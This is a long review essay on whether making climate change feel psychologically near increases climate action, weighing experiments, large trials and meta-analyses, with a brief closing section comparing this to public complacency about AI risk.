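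But simple reassurance can't explain why concern also fell among people whose own property is likely to flood. For them, the distant date of the flooding may have mattered more than its location. A map showing the same flooding at an earlier date would help separate the two explanations. The researchers also expect information about water supplies and sewage to work better than flood maps, but this is only a hypothesis.

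Another possibility is that people who find a message threatening become defensive, and dislike it or look for reasons to dismiss it. Brügger (2013) found signs of both an ordinary response and a defensive one in the same British experiment. The local text increased people's sense of risk and their willingness to act, but people also disliked it more, and this dislike reduced both. These opposing effects could produce an average near zero even if many readers reacted strongly. The evidence for the effect of dislike is correlational, though, because the researchers didn't manipulate how much people disliked the text.

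Schoenefeld and McCauley (2016) tested whether defensiveness depends on people's values. They gave 99 Americans information about a flood in Vermont, a flood in Pakistan, or no flood. People who cared most about their own success and status were less willing to act after reading about Vermont. The Texan researchers looked for the same reaction in a sample nearly five times as large and didn't find it. Their test was not decisive, because their local message hadn't made climate change feel closer, but the original study had only about 33 people per group.

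Ideological defensiveness also poorly explains how people responded to the Californian maps. Concern fell mainly among people who accept the science. If people had rejected the maps because climate change threatened their worldview, concern should have fallen most among sceptics.

A near message can also leave people with nothing to do about the danger. In the registered report, Keller and colleagues asked people how they dealt with their feelings about the article, or how they would advise an upset friend. About 14 percent mentioned acting on the problem, while 20 percent mentioned managing the emotion, for example by telling the friend not to worry. Some reminded themselves that the flood was far away or that the article was fictional. Many of those who didn't think of acting felt that nothing they did would help. The same kinds of answers came up whichever article people had read, which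 could help explain why none of the articles did better than the others.

The passage about the Texan wildfire had two opposing effects on people's willingness to share a post about eating less meat and dairy. It made them more anxious, and anxious people were more willing to share. But apart from its effect on anxiety, the passage made people less willing. The researchers suspect that the scale of the fire made individual action seem pointless, but they didn't measure whether people felt that way.

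To test this explanation properly, researchers would have to vary both distance and advice about what to do. Chu and Yang's 2020 experiment came close by pairing near and far messages with either effects or solutions, but its near messages hardly changed how distant climate change felt. Preparedness emails in Australia combined nearness and advice more successfully. The Stockholm School of Economics' *When climate risk hits home, people listen* reports that people engaged more with emails recommending simple steps, such as clearing gutters, when the emails named their own suburb. Local warnings may be better suited to encouraging adaptation than emissions cuts, because clearing a gutter protects one's own house, while a carbon tax mostly benefits other people.

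Finally, people may not accept a message's framing of climate change as near or distant. Brügger and Pidgeon (2018) interviewed 32 Swiss residents who had read either a local or a global text about climate change. According to Keller and colleagues, the interviewees moved back and forth between near and distant perspectives as they talked, and adjusted what they had read to fit what they already believed.

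## Large trials and stronger interventions

Most experiments on making climate change feel closer have used a short text and a few hundred people. The best evidence for the approach comes from a longer exercise in a far larger trial. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) compared eleven ways of encouraging climate action among 59,440 people in 63 countries. The organisers chose these by screening and merging 36 interventions proposed by behavioural scientists. They randomly assigned each participant to one of the eleven or to a control group that read a passage from *Great Expectations*.

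Donald Hine, who had worked on the successful Australian video experiment, helped design the distance exercise. Participants read that climate change was already affecting every region of the world, then read about two recent disasters in their own part of it. Americans, for example, read about the 2021 heatwave and about hurricanes Harvey and Irma. Next, participants ticked which aspects of their lives climate change affected, from a list that included food production, health and the economy, and learned that the right answer was all of them. Finally, they imagined that all of this was happening today and wrote a few sentences about what it would mean for themselves, their family and friends, and their community.

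| Outcome | Most effective intervention | Result of the distance exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change (0 to 100) | Reducing distance, up 2.3 points | Up 2.3 points |
| Support for nine climate policies (0 to 100) | A letter to a child, to be read in adulthood, up 2.6 points | Higher support, but little effect on sceptics |
| Willingness to share a climate message on social media | Alarming information, up 12.1% | A smaller increase |
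| Work on a tree-planting task | None did better than the control group | Apparently less work |

*Enhancing climate resilience with proximal cues in personalized climate disaster preparedness messaging* counts the letter as a way of reducing social distance too, which would give this approach the best result on two of the four outcomes. But participants were also asked to describe in the letter what they had done, and wanted to do, for the planet. After writing that to a child they love, they may support climate policies to live up to it.

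### What the gain in belief means

The 2.3-point gain in belief is unlikely to be a fluke, since its credible interval runs from 1.6 to 2.9 points. It looks small partly because belief already averaged 85.7 out of 100. The gain closed about a sixth of the remaining gap. The exercise worked best on people who were unsure about climate change. It raised belief even among those who started below 35, so messages that present climate change as close evidently don't have to alienate sceptics.

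Whether nearness caused the gain is less clear. None of the four belief questions asked when or where climate change would do damage, and the researchers didn't measure how distant it felt. The exercise also gave away some of the answers. Its text stated that humans were without doubt the main cause of climate change, and one question asked whether human activities were causing it. But this can't be the whole explanation, because people who only read that 99 percent of climate scientists agree on the point gained less.

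Uneven losses of participants may also have inflated the gain. *The International Climate Psychology Collaboration*, which describes the tournament's data, reports that researchers kept 70.5 percent of the distance group after quality checks, compared with about 75 percent of most groups with shorter tasks. The distance group therefore lost about 6 percent of the people it would have kept at the 75 percent rate. If those people would have averaged 70 out of 100 on belief, losing them raised the group's average by about 1 point. Their loss would explain the full 2.3-point gain only if they would have averaged about 50, which seems too low.

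### More belief but no more trees

After answering the questions, participants could do a tedious task to help the environment. Each page showed 60 numbers, and they had to pick out those with an even first digit and an odd second digit, such as 47. Each completed page funded the planting of a real tree, up to eight trees, and participants could stop at any time. About half completed all eight pages. None of the eleven interventions increased the number of pages completed relative to the control group, and several, including the distance exercise, appeared to reduce it.

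Completing another page of numbers takes more time and effort than agreeing that climate change is an emergency. A person can be certain that the emergency is real and still think that one tree makes no difference, that governments should deal with the problem, or that the survey has gone on long enough. Strengthening belief removes only doubt as a reason for inaction, and most of these participants had little doubt to begin with.

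The distance exercise may also have used up people's patience. Half of those who did it took longer than about 290 seconds, whereas the quickest intervention, a few patriotic sentences and a picture of someone holding the national flag, typically took 13 seconds. The interventions that reduced tree planting were the ones that took longest. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time people spent, five interventions did increase tree planting, but the distance exercise was not among them. The adjustment isn't conclusive, because the researchers couldn't randomly assign how long each person took, and people who write slowly and carefully may also be more likely to finish every page.

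Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest another explanation, that vivid accounts of disaster make planting a tree seem futile. They also considered whether people who had just backed climate policies felt they had done enough. They thought this less likely because people who supported more policies also planted more trees, whichever intervention they had received. But this compares different people. An environmentalist will probably do more of both than a sceptic, even if backing policies makes the environmentalist a little less inclined to plant trees.

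In a linked experiment, academics predicted the effects on belief and policy support better than the general public did, but neither group accurately predicted the effects on tree planting.

### Physical effort for a climate charity

Some of the same participants then did a different task, with a more encouraging result. *Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification increase motivation* (Cutler, Contreras-Huerta and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from 3,055 people in Bulgaria, Greece, Nigeria, Sweden, the UK and the US. Before the task, each person set their maximum by clicking as many boxes as they could in ten seconds. In each of 24 rounds, they chose between resting, which earned 3 credits for charity, and clicking at 50 to 95 percent of their maximum, which earned 4, 12 or 20 credits. Half of the rounds benefited a charity that cuts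 carbon emissions, and the other half a charity that provides food to prevent starvation.

People in the control group chose to work for the food charity slightly more often than for the climate charity, but people who had done the distance exercise had no such preference. Compared with the control group, their balance between the two charities shifted 3.55 percentage points towards the climate charity, or less than half a choice per person over twelve rounds for each charity.

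The figure measures willingness to work for the climate *relative to* food, so it doesn't show that people worked harder for the climate. Suppose the control group chose to work in 80 percent of the food rounds and 76 percent of the climate rounds. If the distance exercise lowered the food rate to about 76 percent and left the climate rate unchanged, the study would report nearly the same gain.

The objection that the result was due to chance is less convincing. Cutler and colleagues tested eleven interventions without adjusting for the number of tests, so even if none of them worked, there was perhaps a 40 percent chance that at least one would appear to. But four reached significance in the main analysis. The distance exercise also had a clearer effect (p < 0.001) in a model that estimated how much having to make an effort reduced the value each person placed on a donation.

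The clicking task differs from tree planting mainly in whether participants could save time by opting out. Skipping the pages of numbers in the tree-planting task ended the survey sooner, but resting took the same ten seconds as clicking, so participants who were tired of a long survey had nothing to gain by resting. Only 27 percent of people were at the ceiling of the clicking task, compared with 61 percent for tree planting, which left more room for improvement. People who planted more trees were about as willing to work for the food charity as for the climate charity, which suggests that tree planting partly measures a general tendency to finish tasks.

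Cutler and colleagues argue that these differences help explain why the two tasks gave different results. They also suggest that stricter attention checks may have contributed. The researchers excluded nearly half of the 5,866 eligible people who reached the clicking task, for misunderstanding the rules or for missing more than a fifth of the rounds.

The tree-planting result is therefore weaker evidence against reducing distance than it first appears. But time is one of the main things people give up for the climate in ordinary life, for example when they take a train instead of a plane or spend a weekend insulating the loft. The clicking task shows at most that the distance exercise can make people favour the climate over another good cause once they have given up the time.

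The same study helps explain why a gain in belief might have no visible effect on behaviour. Belief in climate change had a correlation of only .20 with motivation to work for the climate charity. Suppose beliefs have a standard deviation of 20 points, so that the tournament's gain of 2.3 points is 0.115 standard deviations. Even if the whole correlation were cause and effect, the gain in effort would be

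0.115 × 0.20 ≈ 0.02 standard deviations

An experiment would need nearly 60,000 people, split between two groups, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that. The tournament had about 5,000 in each group.

### Personal relevance and imagined futures

*Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 interventions on 7,624 American adults who believed in climate change. Unlike the previous two studies, it also checked whether climate change felt nearer afterwards.

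Some participants wrote comments explaining why news headlines about climate change mattered to them or to people they knew. This made them more willing to share climate news and petitions, but it didn't strengthen their intentions to act, for example by driving less, eating vegan meals or donating money.

Some exercises in imagining the future did strengthen those intentions. In the most effective one, people pictured themselves living through a bad future that climate action could have prevented. Writing a letter to a child was nearly as effective. Making a plan for a specific action also helped, as did listing the personal benefits of acting over the next six months. Picturing a good future had no clear effect.

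The researchers had expected these exercises to work partly by reducing psychological distance, but none of the exercises made climate change feel closer in time, place or social terms. Imagining a bad future for oneself increased fear, anger and perceived risk, while the letter increased anger, hope and determination. Listing personal benefits made people feel more capable of acting. Sinclair and colleagues concluded that reducing distance may not be necessary to motivate action. It could still help, but the results don't settle whether it would, because the exercises left felt distance unchanged.

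The experiment offers another example of a belief changing without a matching change in plans. People who learned how much various actions cut emissions came to see those actions as more effective, but didn't intend to do more of them. People may also do less than they intend. Participants could click through to sign real petitions, but a programming error lost some of the records.

The Australian experiment with emails about preparing for bushfires did record real behaviour. A bank emailed 12,985 homeowners in at-risk areas, naming the homeowner's suburb in the subject line and heading of about half the emails. Naming the suburb doubled the share of people who clicked for more advice, from 0.48 percent (31 people) to 0.96 percent (62 people). That is about one extra click for every 200 emails.

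*Enhancing climate resilience with proximal cues in personalized climate disaster preparedness messaging* attributes the result partly to reduced psychological distance, but the researchers didn't measure it. Both versions named the suburb in the main text, so readers of either learned that the danger was local. The familiar name in the heading may simply have caught people's attention. The researchers also didn't find out whether anyone went on to clear their gutters.

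### Personalised stories written with AI

Researchers have since found a more forceful way to make a remote risk feel near, though they haven't yet applied it to climate change. *The As-If Machine* (October 2026) describes an AI system that helps people write stories about their own lives in a possible future. The user contributes text and accepts or rejects each of the system's suggestions. A user might write about waiting months to see a specialist because the government had cut grants for scientific training.

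The researchers ran two randomised experiments, one about science funding and the other about protecting satellites from cyberattack. They compared the personalised stories with an expert's story on the same issue, and with stories that people wrote on an unrelated topic using the same system. The table gives the differences, measured in standard deviations.

| Issue | Felt closeness, compared with the expert's story | Felt closeness, compared with the unrelated topic | Attitudes, compared with the expert's story |
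|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Satellite security | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.54 |

Few ordinary climate messages have changed felt distance by as much as 0.80, but a person who spends time building a remote risk into a story about their own life can come to feel much closer to it.

But closeness doesn't explain the change in attitudes well. Closeness rose by almost the same amount on both issues, while attitudes changed more than three times as much on satellite security as on science funding.

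The satellite experiment gives a further reason for doubt. Compared with the unrelated topic, the personalised stories changed attitudes by 0.67 standard deviations. Subtracting their advantage over the expert's story gives a rough estimate of what the expert's story achieved by itself:

- felt closeness: 0.90 - 0.38 = 0.52
- attitudes: 0.67 - 0.54 = 0.13

The expert's story made the risk feel about half a standard deviation closer but hardly changed attitudes. Personalising the story made the risk feel a further 0.38 standard deviations closer and changed attitudes by a further 0.54, about four times as much as the expert's story had. Even if attitudes followed closeness perfectly, the added closeness would explain a change of only 0.38. Unless the closeness questions were very imprecise, the personalised stories must have changed attitudes partly by some means other than making the risk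 feel closer.

Emotional involvement is one possible explanation. Another is that people had less settled views on satellite security, which would fit the finding that attitudes changed more among people who knew less about an issue beforehand. Writing a story about a danger may itself be persuasive, because the writer has to think of ways the danger could hurt them. The AI system may also have suggested arguments that weren't in the expert's story.

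Another problem is that *The As-If Machine* measured closeness by asking how easily people could imagine the risk and how relevant it was to them. Someone who has just written about living through a satellite failure will find one easier to imagine, even if they still expect it to be decades away. To isolate the effect of distance, researchers could have everyone use the system to write about the same danger, but set some of the stories in the writer's own life next year and others in a stranger's life fifty years from now.

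Attitudes to climate change may be harder to shift than attitudes to satellites, because most people have been hearing about climate change for years. But a climate version would test the distance explanation much better than ordinary messages do. If it raised felt closeness by 0.90 standard deviations, and the whole correlation between distance and action were causal, action should rise by about 0.22 standard deviations. Testing for that would take about 700 people, compared with more than 3,000 for a typical message.

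## What the reviews and meta-analyses found

Studies of psychological distance conflict so often that a selective reader could build a convincing case for either side. Several teams have reviewed the whole literature, and their conclusions have grown steadily more sceptical since 2020. The earlier reviews described and sorted studies. In 2026, Langlais and colleagues pooled the results in two meta-analyses, one of correlational studies and one of experiments.

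### Reviews before 2026

McDonald, Chai and Newell published an early review in 2015. Rode, Dent and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing climate change attitudes in the United States*, cite it for the view that experiments on reducing distance had produced mixed results. In 2023, Newell argued for moving on from the idea of psychological distance.

The review most favourable to the psychological distance explanation is *The Psychological Distance and Climate Change* (2020), by Maiella, La Malva and colleagues. They searched five databases, found 253 articles and kept 19. They concluded that people are generally more inclined to act when climate change seems near and concrete. But they also described studies in which people saw it as real and did nothing, and others in which people acted even though it seemed remote.

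Their "generally" summarizes very different kinds of evidence. The 19 articles include the British survey by Spence and colleagues, the Australian video experiment and the interviews in North Frisia. One of them, by Milfont and colleagues, measured how far 5,815 New Zealanders lived from the coast. People farther inland believed less in climate change and supported regulating emissions less. But people can live inland without feeling that climate change is far away, and inland and coastal people may also differ in their jobs and politics.

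Another of the 19 had the opposite result. Griffioen and colleagues gave 197 Dutch students exercises meant to change how abstractly they thought and how socially distant they felt. Students in the socially distant condition cut their electricity use more than those in the socially near condition.

Maiella and colleagues also set out to exclude papers that considered other psychological variables related to climate behaviour, and they dropped six articles on similar grounds late in the process. Such a rule can remove the studies most likely to show that something else explains the link between distance and action. They didn't always apply it, since they kept *Climate Change From a Distance*, which controlled for scepticism and found that most of the link disappeared.

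Keller and colleagues reviewed a much larger set of studies in 2022. They narrowed 870 search results to 84 studies from 73 publications: 25 questionnaire surveys, eight qualitative studies and 51 experiments. Several surveys found that people who felt farther from climate change were less willing to act, while others found no direct link or an indirect link through concern.

The link between psychological distance and action also depended on which kind of action was measured. In Fesenfeld and Rinscheid's survey of Germans and Americans, people who saw climate change as close in time were more supportive of climate policy in general, but no more supportive of policies aimed at meat or petrol cars, which would have required them to give something up.

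The experiments were less favourable still. Some found stronger intentions after near messages, but only three of those also made climate change feel nearer. Several found no difference in policy support, two found more support after near messages, and two found more in the distant condition. One of the last two was a test of a video game by Fox and colleagues on 190 American students.

Keller and colleagues deliberately left out effect sizes for these outcomes because listing them would have suggested that the studies were comparable, as Keller explains in a doctoral thesis that contains a version of the review. The worry is reasonable, since "distance" in this literature can mean a date on a timeline, a scroll across a map or a belief about who will suffer. But without effect sizes, readers could not tell a near-zero effect from a useful one that small experiments repeatedly failed to detect.

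The review also concluded that construal level theory can't unify this research, partly because the four kinds of distance don't always rise and fall together as the theory assumes. Western participants often think climate damage is happening now in distant places and will reach their own area later. If a survey averages the four into one score, someone who expects distant harm now gets the same score as someone who expects local harm later, even though the two might respond differently to a local flood warning.

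van Valkengoed and colleagues gave the most sceptical verdict in 2023. They treated polls, correlations and experiments as separate questions, which prevents a correlation from passing as evidence that a campaign will work. A summary by the British Psychological Society describes their correlational evidence as mixed: some studies linked distance to less action, some found no relationship, and some found a link for only certain elements of distance. Of 30 experiments, 25 did not show that reducing distance increased climate action, according to Earth.com's *Study: Most people view climate change as a very important issue* (2023). The press release, *Most people feel 'psychologically close' to climate change, find researchers* (2023), quotes the researchers as finding "no consistent evidence".

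Defenders cite the 63-country trial in reply, as *Enhancing climate resilience with proximal cues in personalized climate disaster preparedness messaging* does. But the distance exercise in that trial did best at strengthening belief, and van Valkengoed and colleagues were asking about action.

### Counting studies and pooling them

Van Valkengoed and colleagues counted 25 failures in 30 experiments, but a real effect could produce the same tally. Suppose that each experiment had 200 participants and that reducing distance raised action by 0.14 standard deviations every time. An experiment of that size would detect the effect only about one time in six, so about five of the 30 would succeed and 25 would fail.

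If the same 30 experiments were pooled, they would have 6,000 participants, and the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 0.09 to 0.19. A reader would conclude from the pooled estimate that the method has a small but dependable effect, not that it usually fails, as the tally would suggest.

The tally is also compatible with reducing distance having worked well in five situations and not at all in the other 25, or with the five positive results being luck. If reducing distance never had any effect, and each team had run one test and reported it honestly, an average of fewer than one of the 30 experiments would have found a significant increase in action. That makes luck alone a harder explanation to accept, but many of these experiments measured several outcomes and analyzed liberals and conservatives separately, so there were more than 30 opportunities for a false positive.

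Another weakness of counting studies is that a class of students counts as much as a national sample. The experiments in Keller and colleagues' review ranged from 32 participants to about 22,000, with a median of 330. Meta-analysts give more weight to precise results, and they can use a small positive difference that falls short of statistical significance instead of recording it as a failure.

Pooling results takes much more work, which may be one reason nobody did it sooner. Rode and colleagues pooled experiments on Americans' climate attitudes. Of the 75 reports that met their criteria, only 15 included the numbers they needed. They requested the missing data for the other 60 and received it for 48.

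No meta-analysis devoted to distance and climate action seems to have existed before 2026, but their analysis comes closest. It included six samples of people who had received messages presenting climate change as near, but excluded studies that measured only behaviour or intentions.

### The two pooled estimates

Langlais and colleagues preregistered both of their meta-analyses, publishing their plans in advance. This makes it harder to pick the analysis with the most striking result, but it can't fix flaws in the original studies.

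| | Correlational studies | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Number of studies | 40 | 34 |
| Participants | 36,305 | 57,855 |
| Pooled result | r = -.24 | r = .03 |

Both results are in the direction that the distance explanation predicts. People who feel farther from climate change do less about it, and messages that present it as near lead people to do slightly more. But the second effect is very small. A randomly chosen person from the near group would score higher on action than a randomly chosen person from the far group about 51.7 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the messages made no difference.

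With so many participants, sampling error alone would give the experimental estimate an interval of only about .02 to .04. Real differences between experiments would widen it, perhaps enough to include zero. Even so, a typical near message almost certainly doesn't have the kind of effect promised in campaign guides. An ordinary experiment with 330 participants would have about an 8 percent chance of detecting an effect of .03, which explains much of the apparent inconsistency in the published results.

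The total of 57,855 participants is slightly smaller than the 59,440 in the 63-country trial, so the pool can't contain that whole trial, though it could contain the roughly 10,000 people in the trial's distance and control groups. The 34 experiments average about 1,700 participants, five times the median in Keller and colleagues' review. A few very large studies must therefore supply much of the total, and their methods could strongly influence the estimate.

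Publication bias probably can't explain the low experimental result, because adding the missing experiments would normally push .03 closer to zero. The same bias could have inflated the correlation. A preference for publishing surprising null results might have lowered the experimental result, especially after researchers began to criticise the distance explanation, but only a strong preference could hide a substantial benefit.

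### Is a correlation of -.24 weak?

Squaring -.24 gives about .06, so perceived distance goes along with roughly 6 percent of the variation in climate action. Put that way, it sounds like very little. In terms of pairs of people, the chance that the one who feels nearer to climate change also does more is

1/2 + arcsin(.24)/π ≈ .58

or about 58 percent, if both measures follow a bell curve. Someone who tried to guess which of two neighbours had insulated their house by asking how distant climate change felt would be wrong about two times in five.

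But this is a demanding standard, because most single beliefs and attitudes predict behaviour poorly. By a common rule of thumb, a correlation of .1 is small and .3 is medium. Perceived distance predicts action about as well as hope does, and its correlation with action is much stronger than the correlation between experience of extreme weather and people's views. People who see climate change as one standard deviation nearer than average score noticeably higher on action, by almost half a standard deviation, than people who see it as one standard deviation farther than average.

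Measurement error also weakens correlations. Suppose that 80 percent of the variation in a distance scale and 70 percent of the variation in an action scale are real, and that the rest is noise. The correlation without the noise would be

.24 / √(.80 × .70) ≈ .32

This correction can't remove the influence of shared causes such as scepticism, though.

"Weak" is therefore a poor description of the correlation as a predictor, at least compared with others in psychology. It is a fairer description of how much inaction distance could explain. Imagine a country where people rate the distance of climate change at 2.2 on average, on a scale from 1 to 5 with a standard deviation of 0.9. A perfect campaign persuades everyone to answer 1. If the entire correlation were cause and effect, action would rise by

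(2.2 - 1) / 0.9 × .24 ≈ 0.32 standard deviations

The average person would then do more than about 63 percent of people did before the campaign. Any government would welcome that, but most of the gap between what people do and what climate targets require would probably remain. No real campaign will move everyone to the end of the scale, and part of the correlation almost certainly isn't causal.

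Correlations in individual surveys have also ranged from strong, in Australia in 2014, to very weak, among British households. A figure of -.24 describes neither case, and a council can't use it to work out which of the two its own residents resemble.

### Why surveys and experiments give such different numbers

The correlation of -.24 and the experimental result of .03 measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't mean that seven eighths of the link between distance and action disappears when researchers test it experimentally. The correlation describes how action varies across the whole range of felt distance, from people who expect a flood this winter to people who expect nothing in their lifetimes, while the experimental result is the effect of a message that moves people a short way along that range.

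The size of that movement can be used to put the two on the same scale. An r of .03 is a standardised difference of about 0.06. If a message affects action only by changing felt distance, then

effect of one standard deviation of distance = change in action / change in felt distance

In the first American map experiment by Schuldt and colleagues, the near version reduced felt distance by 0.45 standard deviations. If that were typical of the 34 experiments, changing felt distance by a full standard deviation would have an effect of 0.06 / 0.45, or about 0.13. Loy and Spence's texts changed felt distance in space by 0.87 standard deviations. If that were typical, the effect would be about 0.07. The table also includes a very weak message and the point at which the experiments would match the surveys exactly.

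| Change in felt distance | Where it comes from | Implied effect of a full standard deviation on action | Compared with 0.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | Chu and Yang's 2020 experiment, for place | 0.46 | Almost twice as large |
| 0.25 | Chosen to match the surveys | 0.24 | The same |
| 0.45 | Schuldt and colleagues, first experiment | 0.13 | Just over half |
| 0.87 | Loy and Spence, for place | 0.07 | Less than a third |

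So if the average message brought climate change only a quarter of a standard deviation closer, the experiments would be consistent with the whole correlation being causal. Messages that weak are common. In one of the experiments with manipulation checks in Keller's thesis, Duan and colleagues showed 450 Americans images that changed felt distance in space by 0.30 and had no reliable effect on the other three kinds. Fox and colleagues' game changed felt distance by about 0.35. Kim and Ahn's advertisement, which described the effects of climate change either next summer or at the end of the century, had a larger effect in a pretest, changing felt distance in time by 0.68 among Americans and 0.62 among South Koreans.

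Changes of 0.3 to 0.7 would imply that a full standard deviation of distance affects action by about 0.09 to 0.20. At 0.09, a little over a third of the correlation would be causal, and at 0.20, more than four fifths would be.

These figures are only an illustration, because they depend on several assumptions that are probably false in some of the experiments. The most important is that messages affect action only by changing how distant climate change feels. A story about a local flood may also frighten readers, which could lead them to act even if climate change feels no closer. The calculation would then overestimate the effect of distance. If the same story annoys readers or makes them feel helpless, that could cancel out a real benefit of nearness, and the calculation would underestimate the effect.

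The calculation also assumes that the experiments and the surveys measured the same kind of distance, but the map experiment measured only how distant the Maldives felt. If the shorter scroll made the islands feel 0.45 standard deviations closer but climate change only 0.10 closer, the right divisor is 0.10, and the implied effect rises to 0.60. That is implausibly large, which suggests that dividing by such a small change mostly magnifies noise.

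Third, the examples may not be typical of the 34 experiments, because researchers who check whether a message changed felt distance may design stronger messages than the many who don't.

Finally, the calculation equates a passing feeling with a long-held belief. A woman who has long expected her village to flood may have joined a residents' group, read about heat pumps and voted accordingly. Long-held closeness could therefore matter more than a brief experiment can show. It could also matter less, if people like her acted first and came to feel closer as a result.

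A hot summer might change how distant climate change feels for longer than reading a text does. In July 2026, Agir-ESE (2026), a French website on health and the environment, listed an article on whether the direct effects of warming that people in France were then feeling could make climate change seem closer and so encourage people to act. According to the site's summary, a new meta-analysis shows a more complicated picture. Weather isn't randomly assigned to individuals, but it reaches everyone in a region, including people who would never sign up for a psychology study.

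The same arithmetic allows a fairer comparison of the surveys with the experiments. If the correlation in the surveys were entirely causal and messages changed felt distance by 0.45, the experiments should have produced an r of about .05. They produced .03, and differences in methods could account for a gap that small. If messages had changed felt distance by 0.87, the predicted r would be about .10, and a result of .03 would be much harder to reconcile with a fully causal link.

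Langlais and colleagues are more hopeful, and think good manipulations could have effects above r = .10 on intentions, or a standardised difference of about 0.20. If a message worked only by making climate change feel closer, and the pooled correlation were entirely causal, the message would have to make climate change feel about 0.84 standard deviations closer to have that effect. Only Loy and Spence's texts and Wharton's texts and images have come close to doing this. If half of the correlation were causal, the required shift would be 1.7 standard deviations. A smaller shift would be enough if distance has a stronger link with intentions than with other kinds of action, or if the message also works in another way, for example by bringing back a frightening memory. In the second case, though, the message's success would be weaker evidence about distance.

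The experiments are therefore good evidence that the messages researchers have tried do very little to increase climate action, but much weaker evidence about whether feeling distant keeps people from acting. The results are consistent with a causal effect of almost zero, but also with one that accounts for most of the correlation. Settling the question would require a method that reliably makes climate change feel much closer and changes little else.

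### Differences that an average can hide

The effect of near messages could vary around the average of .03. The average would be the same if a quarter of the experiments had a true effect of .12 and the others had none. The earlier reviews suggest several places where the effect might be larger.

One is adaptation. Niles and colleagues surveyed 490 New Zealand farmers and found that their plans to adapt depended mainly on worries about local conditions. The main limit was water in Hawke's Bay, and both water and temperature in Marlborough. Past weather had not made the farmers more concerned about climate change globally. A farmer who changes crops or irrigation benefits personally, which is not true of cutting emissions. If near messages work for adaptation but not for mitigation, a pooled figure for "climate action" will misstate the effect on both.

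Another possibility is that reducing psychological distance works only in combination with something else. In the timeline experiment by Soliman and colleagues, neither making the date look nearer nor giving students information about social norms had any effect by itself. Students who received both had stronger intentions to act and reported more environmentally friendly behaviour in the following weeks. *Psychological distance and pro-environmental behavior* also concludes that there is little evidence that reducing distance works "on its own". But the experiment divided only 147 students into four groups of about 37. Comparing two groups of that size is likely to detect a difference only if it is about 0.65 standard deviations or more, so the combined effect is as likely to be due to chance as to be real until a larger study repeats it.

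The audience may also matter. South Koreans who saw Kim and Ahn's advertisement about the end of the century found the effects it described more imminent and relevant than Americans did, and had stronger intentions to use low-energy light bulbs. When the advertisement was about next summer, the two groups didn't differ. Loy and Spence got a similar result by showing some British participants a video of a man dancing in places around the world, meant to strengthen their sense of belonging to humanity. Among those who saw the video, it made less difference whether the text was about near or far effects.

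Keller suggests that people who see the world as connected are less discouraged by distant information. If so, messages about nearby effects would mainly help people who would otherwise ignore anything far away, and a charity with an internationally minded audience could write about Bangladesh without losing support. The idea is plausible and fairly easy to test. But researchers have proposed many traits that might alter the effect of distance, including empathy, values, politics and thinking style. With so many, some would have produced a significant result by chance, and the results for politics already conflict. None of these findings is strong enough yet to base a campaign on.

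### How other interventions compare

Near messages aren't unusually ineffective compared with other climate messages. Rode and colleagues pooled experiments that randomly assigned Americans to a treatment or control group, then measured their attitudes to climate change. Across 69 samples, messages meant to strengthen those attitudes did so by an average of g = 0.08, where g is a version of d corrected for small samples. The 95 percent prediction interval, which estimates where the true effect of a new message would fall, ran from -0.04 to 0.19. Messages meant to make people more sceptical had a larger effect, at g = -0.29.

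Policy support barely changed (g = 0.01), although people became somewhat more convinced that climate change was happening (g = 0.12). Rode and colleagues suggest that this is because policies imply costs, and because people have to accept the problem before they can judge a solution. Similarly, in the 63-country trial, the distance exercise strengthened belief but did not lead people to plant more trees.

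Messages that presented climate change as near did better than most (g = 0.13), while those that presented it as distant averaged 0.04. Rode and colleagues named near messages among the most promising kinds, along with emotional and religious ones. But the figure for near messages came from only six samples, and the researchers warn that tests based on so few are not valid. The prediction interval runs from -0.10 to 0.36, a range that extends from a small backfire to one of the best results in the field.

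Interventions aimed directly at behaviour have had larger effects. Rode and colleagues cite a 2012 meta-analysis by Osbaldiston and Schott that found an average effect of g = 0.45 on environmental behaviour. In 2023, Bergquist, Thiel and colleagues combined earlier meta-analyses of interventions tested in the field, such as financial incentives and comparisons with other people. They found an average effect of d = 0.31, which fell when they corrected for publication bias.

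The last column of the table gives the chance that a randomly chosen person who received the intervention scores higher than one in the comparison group.

| Intervention | Outcome | Average effect (d or g) | Chance of a higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing distance (Langlais and colleagues) | Climate action | 0.06 | 52% |
| Any supportive climate message (Rode and colleagues) | Climate attitudes | 0.08 | 52% |
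| Near messages (Rode and colleagues) | Climate attitudes | 0.13 | 54% |
| Field interventions, before bias correction | Climate-related behaviour | 0.31 | 59% |
| Behavioural interventions, 2012 | Environmental behaviour | 0.45 | 62% |

The comparison puts near messages at a slight disadvantage. Many distance experiments gave the other group a message about far-off effects, so they measured only the benefit of choosing a near example over a distant one. The field interventions were usually compared with no intervention. Some also targeted habits such as recycling, which are easier to change than votes on a carbon tax. But even if bias correction halved the field estimate, it would still be more than twice the estimate for reducing distance.

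The best argument for near messages is that they can cost very little. Suppose half of the people who read about a distant flood would sign a petition. If they read about a local flood instead, a difference of 0.06 would raise that to about 52.4 percent, or 24,000 extra signatures for every million readers. A newspaper that has already decided to run a story about flooding can get that benefit just by choosing a local example. But a city with a fixed budget that spends money on making climate change feel closer has less left for insulation grants.

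## Distance as an explanation of complacency about AI risk

Some people fear that artificial intelligence (AI) systems could escape human control and perhaps cause human extinction. Much like climate campaigners, they wonder why the public isn't doing more about the danger. Some of them say it's because the danger feels unreal or remote.

The online essay *Can someone, anyone, make superintelligence a more concrete concept?* gives one of the clearest versions of this answer. It argues that the public is indifferent to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, largely because the idea is so abstract. It asks other writers to help make it "feel real and present" so that people will respond better to the risk. It compares the danger to odourless household gas, which people can't detect until someone adds a smell.

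The essay never mentions psychological distance or construal level theory, but like the climate guides, it argues that people would respond if the threat were concrete and present. It also blames hubris and the denial of death. One reader replied that if the appropriate response to superintelligence is depression, they were "quite happy to have some intellectual distance from it". For this reader, as for some of the North Frisians interviewed about climate change, distance is a way of coping. A message that removed that distance might make such people more miserable without making them more active.

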